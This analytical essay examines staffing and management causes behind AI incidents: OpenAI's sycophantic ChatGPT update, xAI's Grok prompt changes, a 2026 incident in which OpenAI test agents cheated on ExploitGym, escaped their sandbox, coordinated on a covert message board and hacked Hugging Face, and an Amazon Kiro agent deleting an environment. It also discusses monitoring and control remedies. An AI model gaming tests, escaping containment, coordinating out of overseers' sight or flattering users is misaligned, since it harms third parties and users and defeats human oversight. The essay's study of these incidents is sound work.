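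This account differs from OpenAI's, in which hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some worried more about tone and style. Both may be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't name it in its formal test results. The difference matters because overruling a team that has identified the problem is less forgivable than overruling a vague feeling.

The two accounts also disagree about the repair. OpenAI told users that it had restored a version "with more balanced responses". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just complained on X that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among them. They also report that OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's review doesn't mention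 this second choice between capability and behaviour, which the company made within days of the first.

The newspaper describes the technical cause less carefully than OpenAI does. It reports that teams "discovered the culprit": too much weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's review, which the company called an early assessment, described several changes that may have combined to cause the flattery.

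### The size of the team and the pressure on it

In August 2025 OpenAI told staff in a memo that it would merge its small Model Behavior team, of roughly 14 researchers, into a larger group called Post Training, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by TechBriefly (2025). The team's founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project. OpenAI's review doesn't mention these facts or several others, and some of them help explain the launch much more than others.

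| Organizational fact | Source | What connects it with the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Four employees say that HH did well on daily returns, and OpenAI confirms that good user tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of distress | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | It may explain why the company underestimated the harm, but not why it overruled its testers |
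| OpenAI had rapidly hired thousands of people, many from companies that try to keep users on their screens | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Nobody quoted says that recent hires made the decision; Turley had joined in 2022 |
| The company was under heavy commercial pressure | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | The most explicit evidence, an urgent staff message about competition, dates from October 2025 |
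| Model Behavior had about 14 researchers | TechBriefly | Nothing; the figure also dates from four months after the launch |
| Safety researchers had left, and OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing | Georgetown Law | The order of events |

The return rate is the best-supported explanation for HH's launch. But users also said they preferred HH, so OpenAI might have launched it even if it hadn't counted how often they came back.

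Understaffing is a weaker explanation than the team's size of 14 suggests, because the team noticed the problem in time. Twice as many testers might have argued more forcefully or stated their objection more precisely, but by OpenAI's own account, testers lacked the power to stop a launch.

The Georgetown technologists' brief discusses the loss of safety staff in its section on how the model became so sycophantic. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future, much more powerful systems. Nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such systems reportedly left in the following months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These events are worrying, but the brief doesn't show that any of the people who left would have worked on ChatGPT's personality,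 or that shorter testing allowed this update to be released. OpenAI was also already aware of sycophancy when they left, since its published rules for models included not being sycophantic.

Model Behavior's merger in August came too late to have caused the flattering update. It matters for the remedy, though, because OpenAI had just promised to give testers' judgement more weight. A behaviour team inside the group that trains the models can object earlier, but it reports to the person whose work it is criticizing. Similar arguments arose when OpenAI merged its safety team into research in 2026. The Next Web reports that the company expected the safety team to be involved from the start, while critics worried that it would lose independence. Nothing published shows how Model Behavior's merger affected later launches.

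### February 2025: xAI blames an employee from OpenAI

xAI's explanations were shorter. In February 2025, about a week after the company released its Grok 3 model, users found an odd line in the system prompt. It told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led engineering, replied in a series of posts on X.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Babuschkin, who attributed the line to an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. He wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. According to eWeek, he said the code reviewers had missed the change. He added that people make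 mistakes and that "we love everyone on the team".

Press summaries went slightly further than the posts. Nolan's article calls the person a "rogue employee", though the posts describe someone who was trying to help. VentureBeat describes a new hire, a natural reading of "yet", but the quoted posts don't mention when the employee joined.

Babuschkin came closer to naming a staffing cause than OpenAI did in either of its posts, but he treated the new employee's unfamiliarity with the company as a fact about that employee. In the posts that reporters quoted, he didn't explain how xAI taught new employees its rules, who supervised this one, or why the reviewers had approved the line or failed to see it. An investigator following the US military's procedure would have had to ask questions like these. An employer that hires from a rival can expect people to bring the rival's habits, so the obvious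 remedy would have been better training or a firmer approval rule, but Babuschkin reported only that xAI had reversed the change.

Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users see the prompt. Users did catch the problem, but only after the line had gone live. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Another commenter replied that they obviously couldn't and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. An engineer at OpenAI objected to managers blaming an employee in public. Such blame goes against blameless practice in either sense of the word.

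OpenAI's review describes a chain of tests and a bad decision in detail but says little about the people involved, such as whether the team was large, tired or new. No individual looks bad, and the company can fix the process without discussing anyone's career. xAI's posts, by contrast, focused on one employee and described the process only vaguely. An account of how xAI prepared newcomers to edit the prompt would have been more useful and fairer to the employee, though xAI was unlikely to include one in posts written while complaints were still coming in.

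### May 2025: an "unauthorized modification"

Three months later, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This time xAI published a formal statement, which VentureBeat reproduces. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values. xAI wrote that it had investigated thoroughly, but it did not say who had made the change or why.

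The statement doesn't mention a "rogue employee" either. Grok used that phrase jokingly when users asked what had happened, so it isn't evidence of what xAI found. xAI did promise to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which strongly suggests that an employee had done so. VentureBeat left open whether the person had a political motive, was disgruntled or was running an experiment that went wrong.

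Others suspected that someone senior had ordered the change. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had wondered since soon after Grok's launch whether he or his lieutenants meddled with its answers for political reasons. If so, the organizational cause would be who had the authority to make such changes rather than inexperience, but no published evidence establishes who was behind this one.

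The remedies were more substantial than in February. xAI promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on changes;
- add checks so that no employee could alter the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI admitted in the statement that somebody had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, so the second remedy addresses a cause that xAI listed. The admission is also a belated reply to De Kraker, since an employee evidently could get around the review. It is unknown whether xAI had tightened the process after February, but if it had, the changes were not enough to prevent this.

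A 24-hour monitoring team is a staffing remedy, which is rare in these documents. It implies that xAI had too few people watching, or nobody at some hours, and the modification was made during the night. But xAI did not list thin staffing as a cause. It presented the team as a way to respond faster to whatever its automated systems missed, and it may have wanted such a team anyway.

### July 2025: old instructions in a code path

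On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's account is the most technical of the three, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to a "code path", software that prepares material for Grok, mistakenly added obsolete instructions to the chatbot's prompt. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X.

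Engineers removed and varied Grok's instructions in repeated experiments and identified three that had caused the problem. These said that Grok wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, they led Grok to echo extremist users instead of refusing them. xAI deleted the instructions, rebuilt the system, published the new prompt, and added more monitoring and pre-release checks.

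The account explains well how the words affected the model, but it includes almost nothing about the people involved. It mentions technical staff who monitor Grok, but not anyone who wrote, reviewed or approved the update, and it doesn't explain why obsolete instructions were still where an update could revive them. Old code often survives because its owner has moved on, or because deleting it is dull work and it appears harmless.

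xAI also did not explain how its May remedies had performed. The new checks covered changes to the prompt, and an update to surrounding software may have altered the prompt without triggering them. If xAI had kept its promise, the monitoring team should have been working by July. Staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok shortly after 3 p.m., but xAI did not say in its account whether they were on that team. Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so the public could not have reviewed it. He recommended publishing every new prompt automatically because the manual process was clearly inadequate.

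A deliberate change to Grok's public instructions is a rival explanation. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek (2025) pointed this out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* two days after the incident, before xAI had published its account. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The deliberate change and the obsolete line pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for an organizational analysis because reviving old code is an accident, whereas asking a chatbot to be less politically correct is a management decision.

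### Turnover at xAI

xAI later lost people on a remarkable scale, which makes it tempting to explain the Grok incidents by turnover. The dates mostly don't fit. The co-founder Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, the month of the first incident. The Next Web (2026) calls this an early signal and dates the real wave to a year later. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February, and Jimmy Ba resigned within a day. That left Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counting half of the founding team gone.

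By mid-March, nine of the 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, as had about a dozen senior engineers, according to Fortune (2026). The last two had left by 28 March. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt later counted more than 50 researchers and engineers who had resigned or been fired or laid off since the acquisition.

Departures in 2026 can't have caused failures in 2025, but both could have a common cause, such as haste or poor management. Musk gave that idea some support in March 2026 when he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", though he was explaining why he was rebuilding the company and didn't mention Grok's prompts. There is also a little evidence of haste from the time. Nolan's article of February 2025 reports that engineers had built Grok 3 in record time, but it doesn't connect that pace with the line about Musk and Trump.

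xAI also appears to have removed some of the people who trained Grok. Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk Appears to Now Be Firing the People Behind Grok*, describes leaked screenshots showing that the company had deactivated the accounts of at least nine senior members of its data annotation team. Such staff prepare the examples from which a model learns. By xAI's account, however, all three failures came from instructions given to a finished model, which is different work.

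The February incident is the only one in which xAI itself pointed to a new employee, and it is evidence about hiring and onboarding more than about departures. A link between the July incident and staff turnover is conjecture. Testing it would require finding out who maintained the obsolete instructions, whether that person had left by 7 July, and whether anyone still at xAI knew that an update could reactivate those instructions.

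## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

When OpenAI explained the 2025 update that made its model flatter users, it admitted that its employees had made a bad decision. The July 2026 incident was much more serious, but OpenAI wrote far less about what its employees had decided and why.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Copies of the models, working as agents that could run commands on computers, left their test environment by exploiting weaknesses in a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private code and data.

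Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to carry out the attack. OpenAI explained in a 38-page technical report, published on 26 August, that they were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for other ways to score. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found they could leave one another notes in the package service and turned it into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also published on 26 August.

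### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

Employees came across the agents' activity at least three times before the break-in.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. This was fairly quick, about two weeks after the first message on 12 May. In its report, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether its members told anyone, stopped anything or thought the matter important. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count this among OpenAI's missed chances to spot the activity. But the team did spot it, so OpenAI missed a chance to act, and it doesn't explain why.

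This may have been the most valuable of the warnings. While agents had the message board and the forbidden internet access, OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, which probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the test. If OpenAI had repaired the training environment in May, the model might have learned less of this habit. OpenAI doesn't make that argument, and the model might have picked up the habit anyway, because OpenAI was also training agents to collaborate through an official tool.

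On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes the machines on a network for ways in. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice or identify who received it, though the word "advised" suggests somebody else had the final say.

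One plausible explanation is that an alert about hacking during a hacking test looks like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a web page with updates from July to September, that it had at first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". It only later saw the cause as misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want. Security staff who saw the activity the same way in June could easily have judged it harmless. They might also have been overworked, new to the research systems or reluctant to spoil the researchers' results. OpenAI published no evidence for or against any of these explanations.

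The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator access. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July, they had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.

In its account of those two days, OpenAI wrote that neither the existence of the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to "leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen activity on it a month before that. OpenAI doesn't explain why these leaders didn't know. The responders in June may have closed the case without a write-up, a different shift may have handled the failure in July, or there may have been no rule requiring staff to report such a finding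 to more senior people.

Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI doesn't say who approved this, or what they had to check first. The decision looks defensible given what the leaders knew, since staff had found a hole, closed it and told the software's developer. Leaders who knew about the message board would have had reason to ask whether hundreds of agents working together might find another hole. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. METR found that OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and that many of those joined the board as well.

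Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had breached its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the tests, which they began stopping about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls this reversal stunning.

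OpenAI explains this late detection better than it explains the earlier decisions. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on the coding agents its employees used rather than on research. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Choosing what to monitor is a question of priorities, so OpenAI did name one organizational factor. It didn't say who had set the priority, or whether anyone had proposed monitoring research too.

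The report ends with a table of dozens of "key technical events". The table leaves out the team's observation in May, the alert and the advice on 27 June, and the decision to resume on 7 July. A reader who relied on it would learn that agents gained administrator access on 26 June and that the service failed some days later, but not that staff had looked into the activity in between and let it continue.

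Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. That is true, but warnings are easier to recognize after a disaster. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its on-call staff received that summer or how many proved harmless. If there were hundreds, the advice of 27 June was an understandable routine judgement, and the volume of alerts might be a cause of the incident.

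### OpenAI's separate review of its processes

In the report's introduction, OpenAI limited its scope to technical lessons. It added that it was separately reviewing its processes for responding to incidents of this kind, and that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the sentence with "should" instead of "could". With "should", OpenAI would be conceding a mistake, when it conceded only that the response might have come earlier.

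There are good reasons to divide the work. Other companies needed the technical lessons quickly because their own agents might behave the same way. A fair account of what people decided takes longer because investigators have to interview them and let them respond. But OpenAI promised only that the process review would inform further improvements, not that it would publish the findings.

The causes OpenAI names are technical. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, and the failure of its defences to unexpected coordination, unknown software flaws and indirect network paths. Human error comes up once, in a general warning about how security gaps arise. The report contains nothing about turnover, staff tenure, reorganizations or pressure to release a model. The word "workload" appears throughout, but always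 refers to computing jobs.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and includes no reasoning by the company's employees. His larger objection was that OpenAI treats a deep problem with its models as a mostly ordinary one, but the missing employee reasoning is more relevant here. In a blameless postmortem of the kind Allspaw wanted, OpenAI could have given the on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June in two sentences, without naming anyone.

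OpenAI had previously explained why it launched the flattering update despite its testers' unease. The 2026 report describes a comparable decision, in which staff looked at worrying activity and let it continue, but it gives only the outcome, not the reasons.

The different stakes may explain some of this. The flattering update had annoyed OpenAI's own users and endangered some of them, whereas the agents had broken into another company. Outside lawyers took part in the response, and OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike partly to assist them.

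### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI also invited in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

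METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. None is about OpenAI's employees. METR states that OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies were out of scope, and that it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

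OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The table compares them with the human decisions.

| Event | Within METR's dates? | Did METR's questions cover it? | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team notices the message board, around 26 May | No | No | None |
| On-call staff advise against stopping the run, 27 June | Yes | No | None |
| Leaders are unaware of the board, 5 and 6 July | Yes | No | None; OpenAI reports only that they were unaware |
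| Hacking tests resume, 7 July | Yes | No | None, though repairs had just taken place |
| Staff make the link with Hugging Face, 20 July | No | No | A detailed account of how they made it |

Three of the five decisions in the table fall within METR's dates, so the choice of dates isn't the main reason organizational causes are missing. OpenAI left its processes to a separate review, and METR's questions were about the agents. Both documents are clear about their limits, but neither explains why anyone at OpenAI made these decisions.

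Blaming OpenAI alone for this would be unfair, because METR had already published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and six of the seven questions resemble ones in it. METR's expertise is in AI models, and the agents had done things nobody had seen before, so investigating the agents was a sensible use of six days.

The actions of OpenAI's staff might have been quicker to examine. The agents' records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made errors and sometimes adopted the agents' point of view. OpenAI staff's notes and messages about the 27 June alert would probably have fitted on a few pages. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but about the agents and the data.

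Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack, and METR doesn't know why. A time limit may have ended the runs, or someone at OpenAI may have stopped them during the break-in, perhaps for an unrelated reason. If someone did, that person could say what they had noticed.

METR is unusually open about OpenAI's control over what it could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

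METR adds in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt their findings on the agents' behaviour, which are alarming. METR's dependence on companies matters more for the questions it never got to ask. Companies find bad news about their managers harder to accept than bad news about a research model they have already shut down, and an investigator who needs a company's permission for access is poorly placed to insist on examining its management.

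### Causes implied by the remedies

The report's action plan comes closer to addressing organizational causes than its findings do. OpenAI promised changes to security, monitoring, model training, and incident response. The table lists the changes that affect what staff must do or may decide.

| Remedy | Weakness it implies | Where it might have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Set levels of severity at which staff must escalate a model's behaviour, such as unauthorized contact between agents | Staff had no common rule for when to report such behaviour | Late May and 27 June |
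| Specify which teams must join the response | Security staff could handle a case without specialists in model behaviour | 27 June and 5 July |
| Clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart | It was unclear who had these powers | 27 June and 7 July |
| Pause an activity after a serious alert unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Activity continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it | 27 June |
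| Build tools to halt tests across the whole company | Responders had no fast and reliable way to stop them | 19 and 20 July |

These changes are stronger evidence than the average remedy, because OpenAI itself connects them with the incident. It writes that the incident showed how hard it is to classify such behaviour as either a safety or a security matter, and that the changes should help it catch early signals like the ones it had seen. It presents the new rules as additions to an existing plan for AI safety incidents, which implies that the plan was vague, not that OpenAI had no plan.

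Of the causes implied by the remedies, the lack of an escalation rule has the best support. A rule that contact between agents must always go to a specialist would have worked on 27 June whatever the on-call staff thought of the run, and would have made the leaders more likely to know about the message board by 5 July. Clearer decision rights would have made little difference on 27 June if the on-call staff sincerely thought the run was harmless, because they would have given the same advice to whoever was in charge. Unclear authority is a better candidate for 7 July, when somebody had to approve the restart.

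None of the remedies is about staffing. OpenAI doesn't promise to hire responders, reduce their workload or train them on the research systems, yet it is giving them more to do. Monitoring will cover far more activity, and staff will receive the most serious alerts at any hour and have half an hour to rule out a false alarm. xAI at least promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. OpenAI may have enough people for the new duties, but it doesn't say, and an overstretched team could end up treating a good rule as a formality.

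An early test came on 20 September, when an agent in training again reached an outside system. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, which was much better than in June, when they saw the activity and let it run, but well over the rule's 30 minutes. The alert may not have counted as serious enough for the rule to apply, or staff may have recognized the danger quickly and needed the rest of the time to shut the work down. OpenAI has since set up a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This would help if the delay was in shutting the work down, but not if staff were slow to decide.

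### What OpenAI has published since August

In later statements, OpenAI acknowledged to some extent that it was part of the problem. In September it disclosed six more cases of misbehaving models. When Fried and Sabin (2026) asked why for *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI blamed inadequate security controls and models that had improved faster than it could have predicted. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, said it was a combination, and that "there are also things internally that we can change and improve".

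If the models' abilities came as a surprise, OpenAI's staff may have made reasonable decisions based on an outdated idea of the danger. But Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. If the experts are right, the next question is why a company with OpenAI's resources hadn't taken those precautions. The answer probably involves priorities, deadlines or the standing of its security staff. Chen didn't specify which internal matters needed to change.

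On the same day, OpenAI introduced new disclosure rules, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. According to Fried and Sabin, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies will take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them.

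A member of the team that saw the message board in May would now have a clear route for reporting it, but that route is for reports about models. An employee who believed an incident happened because a team was exhausted, or because a manager wanted results by Friday, would be making a different kind of complaint, and the leaders it might concern would make the final decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommends that developers prepare safety documentation before they continue training an advanced model. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operational guidelines and the investigation of misalignment incidents. A developer that followed this advice would have to treat its investigations as evidence that further training is safe, which would give it a reason to find out why people missed earlier warnings.

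OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. According to 日本時事新聞, it sets out how OpenAI contains, monitors and tests its models at each stage from training to release. It also commits the company to investigating failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm. These rules are for the future, and it remains unclear whether OpenAI has finished the review of its processes that it mentioned in August, or published any of it.

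Until it does, outsiders can't fairly blame the incident on a shortage of staff, inexperience or a rush to release a model. The same caution applies to OpenAI's merger of its safety team into its research organization in 2026. If the merger took effect after 7 July, it could not have influenced decisions made before the break-in. To connect it with the incident, an investigator would need to show that it changed who received an alert or who could stop a test.

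OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records, which should show who was on call on 27 June, how well those people knew the research systems, and how many other alerts they were handling. The records may also show who received the advice to let the run continue, and whether anyone involved in the restart on 7 July had read about the message board.

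## Amazon's outages, its layoffs and its AI coding tools

Outsiders had no good evidence for blaming OpenAI's July 2026 incident on staffing, but Amazon's critics were more confident that staffing contributed to its outages. After a huge outage in October 2025, one critic said the diagnosis was slow because experienced engineers had left. The argument came up again in 2026, when reporters linked further failures to Amazon's AI coding tools. The Financial Times reported that Amazon disputes any link between its job cuts and its outages.

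### The AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region caused a disruption that lasted about 14 and a half hours. The disruption started the argument about staffing, although AI coding tools did not cause it. AWS explained it in far more detail than Amazon explained the later failures.

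AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in the wrong order. The fault was in the software that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers use DNS to look up the network address for a name.

One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in use. Suppose one Enactor started on plan 100 and ran into long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many more plans, and a second Enactor applied plan 150 and began deleting very old ones. At that moment the slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced plan 150 with plan 100. The second Enactor then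 deleted plan 100, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. Engineers had to repair the empty record because the software couldn't.

DynamoDB failed at 11:48 p.m. Engineers had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Most of the outage came after that, as other systems failed in turn. The software that manages the physical servers behind AWS's virtual machines had lost contact with many of them, and it tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out and piled up. AWS wrote that there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this, so its engineers proceeded carefully. After several attempts, they began limiting new work and restarting machines at 4:14 a.m., which solved that problem by 5:28 a.m.

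AWS promised to fix the race condition, limit how much capacity its load balancers can remove at once, improve how it slows incoming work, and test the recovery of its server-management software. It did not mention staffing, although it could have under its own rules for such documents, which commit it to giving the "factors that contributed to the issue". The missing recovery procedure comes closest to an organizational factor, but AWS mentioned it only to explain why the engineers were careful. It did not say why nobody had written a procedure, or explicitly promise to write one.

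### Corey Quinn's evidence

Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, made the staffing argument in The Register, a technology news site, before AWS published its summary. According to The A.V. Club's *AWS outage puts a spotlight on Amazon's AI-related layoffs*, he argued that many senior engineers had left and that those who remained did not know the intricacies of keeping AWS running. He blamed layoffs, but also resignations and anger over Amazon's return-to-office policy.

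Business of Tech (2025) relays two of his figures. Amazon laid off more than 27,000 people between 2022 and 2024, and internal documents put "regretted attrition" at between 69% and 81%. Business of Tech misreads the second figure as the share of employees who regret leaving. In personnel departments, regretted attrition means departures that the employer would have liked to prevent. The percentage is therefore a share of departures, and it doesn't show how many people left.

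Both figures describe Amazon as a whole. To connect them with the outage, someone would have to find out who maintained the DNS software, whether those people had left, and whether they would have recognized the fault sooner. Quinn's only other evidence was the slow diagnosis, which he was also trying to explain.

It isn't obvious that 50 minutes was slow. AWS keeps its public summaries available for at least five years, so a researcher could compare diagnosis times before and after the layoffs. The comparison would be weak, because AWS publishes these summaries only for major failures, and some faults are much harder to find than others.

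Other parts of the official summary are better places to look for a shortage of experience than the one Quinn chose. Experience matters most when there is no written procedure, and engineers had none for the three hours after they repaired DNS. Later that morning, at 6:52 a.m., AWS's monitoring detected trouble with the load balancers, which spread traffic among servers. Engineers didn't switch off an automatic safeguard that was making the trouble worse until 9:36 a.m. Someone who had seen this before might have done so much sooner. But the failure may have been new to everyone, and engineers have good reason to hesitate before disabling a safeguard during an outage.

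### The Kiro incident of December 2025

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had helped cause an AWS outage two months earlier. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

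Amazon replied the next day in a blog post, attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said that only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, had failed, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It added that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any tool or with none. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

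The two accounts of the outage's size are compatible, because a small outage can still last 13 hours. The disagreement about its cause is partly about how far to trace events back. The outage that day required both the wrong permissions and Kiro's use of them to delete the environment.

Most of the companies discussed so far attributed their failures to software and did not mention people. Amazon instead blamed a user in order to clear the software, but its account still did not identify an organizational cause. In HFACS terms, a user's error is an unsafe act, and Amazon did not explain why the user had the wrong permissions or how well that person knew the system.

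One of Amazon's remedies was mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This implies that an engineer could previously get that access without a colleague's review.

Engineers were also under pressure to use Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. An engineer who is expected to use Kiro every week may give it a task that is safer to do by hand. The published accounts don't show that this happened in December, but the goal was a management decision about how engineers should work, and Amazon left it out of its explanation.

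In the same post, Amazon mentioned its internal review process, Correction of Error. The Decoder reports that the company wrote an internal postmortem of this outage. Any discussion of experience or workload would probably be in that postmortem.

### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon said at the time that the cause was "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, told staff that its availability "has not been good recently" and devoted a meeting on 10 March to the outages.

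Internal documents prepared for the meeting, which the Financial Times and CNBC obtained, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a fuller version, which refers to new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The lack of fully established safeguards is an organizational cause because it concerns the rules engineers worked under.

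Before the meeting, somebody deleted the reference to AI from a document meant for Amazon's own staff. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. Outsiders rarely see a cause removed from a draft. The reason is unknown. An editor may have found the subject embarrassing or decided that the statement was wrong.

Amazon took the second view in its public response, describing the outages as separate and unrelated. It said that only one had involved an AI tool and none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It said it had since updated its internal guidance.

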